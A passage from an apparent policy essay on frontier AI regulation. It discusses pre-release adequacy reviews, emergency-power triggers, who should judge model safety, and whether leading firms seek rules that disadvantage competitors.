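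California officials have moved closer to an adequacy review. According to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, they recommended in November 2026 that the state set baseline safety standards, though this is not yet law. The Bureau also warns that an emergency power is of limited use if nobody has decided what evidence would trigger it or tested the shutdown procedure. Bank regulators had much the same complaint about JPMorgan's playbooks.

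Sceptics doubt that anyone is in a position to judge whether a model is safe enough. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks who would set the criteria and make the decision, and would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI. The question is fair, and the government will sometimes answer it badly, but somebody has to answer it before every release. At present the company selling the model does, which Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, thinks is not enough. Existing laws on particular uses also barely cover harm that a model causes inside the company before the model goes on sale.

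Another suspicion is that the leading companies want rules that will hold back their competitors. Webster (2026), in *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma*, asks why the plan these companies are urging on Washington would benefit them. A review could hold competitors back if regulators turned the leaders' habits into minimum standards, since the leaders would already comply and everyone else would have to pay to catch up. Regulators could reduce this problem by letting a smaller developer use a different test, as long as the developer could show that the test was just as likely to detect a dangerous model.
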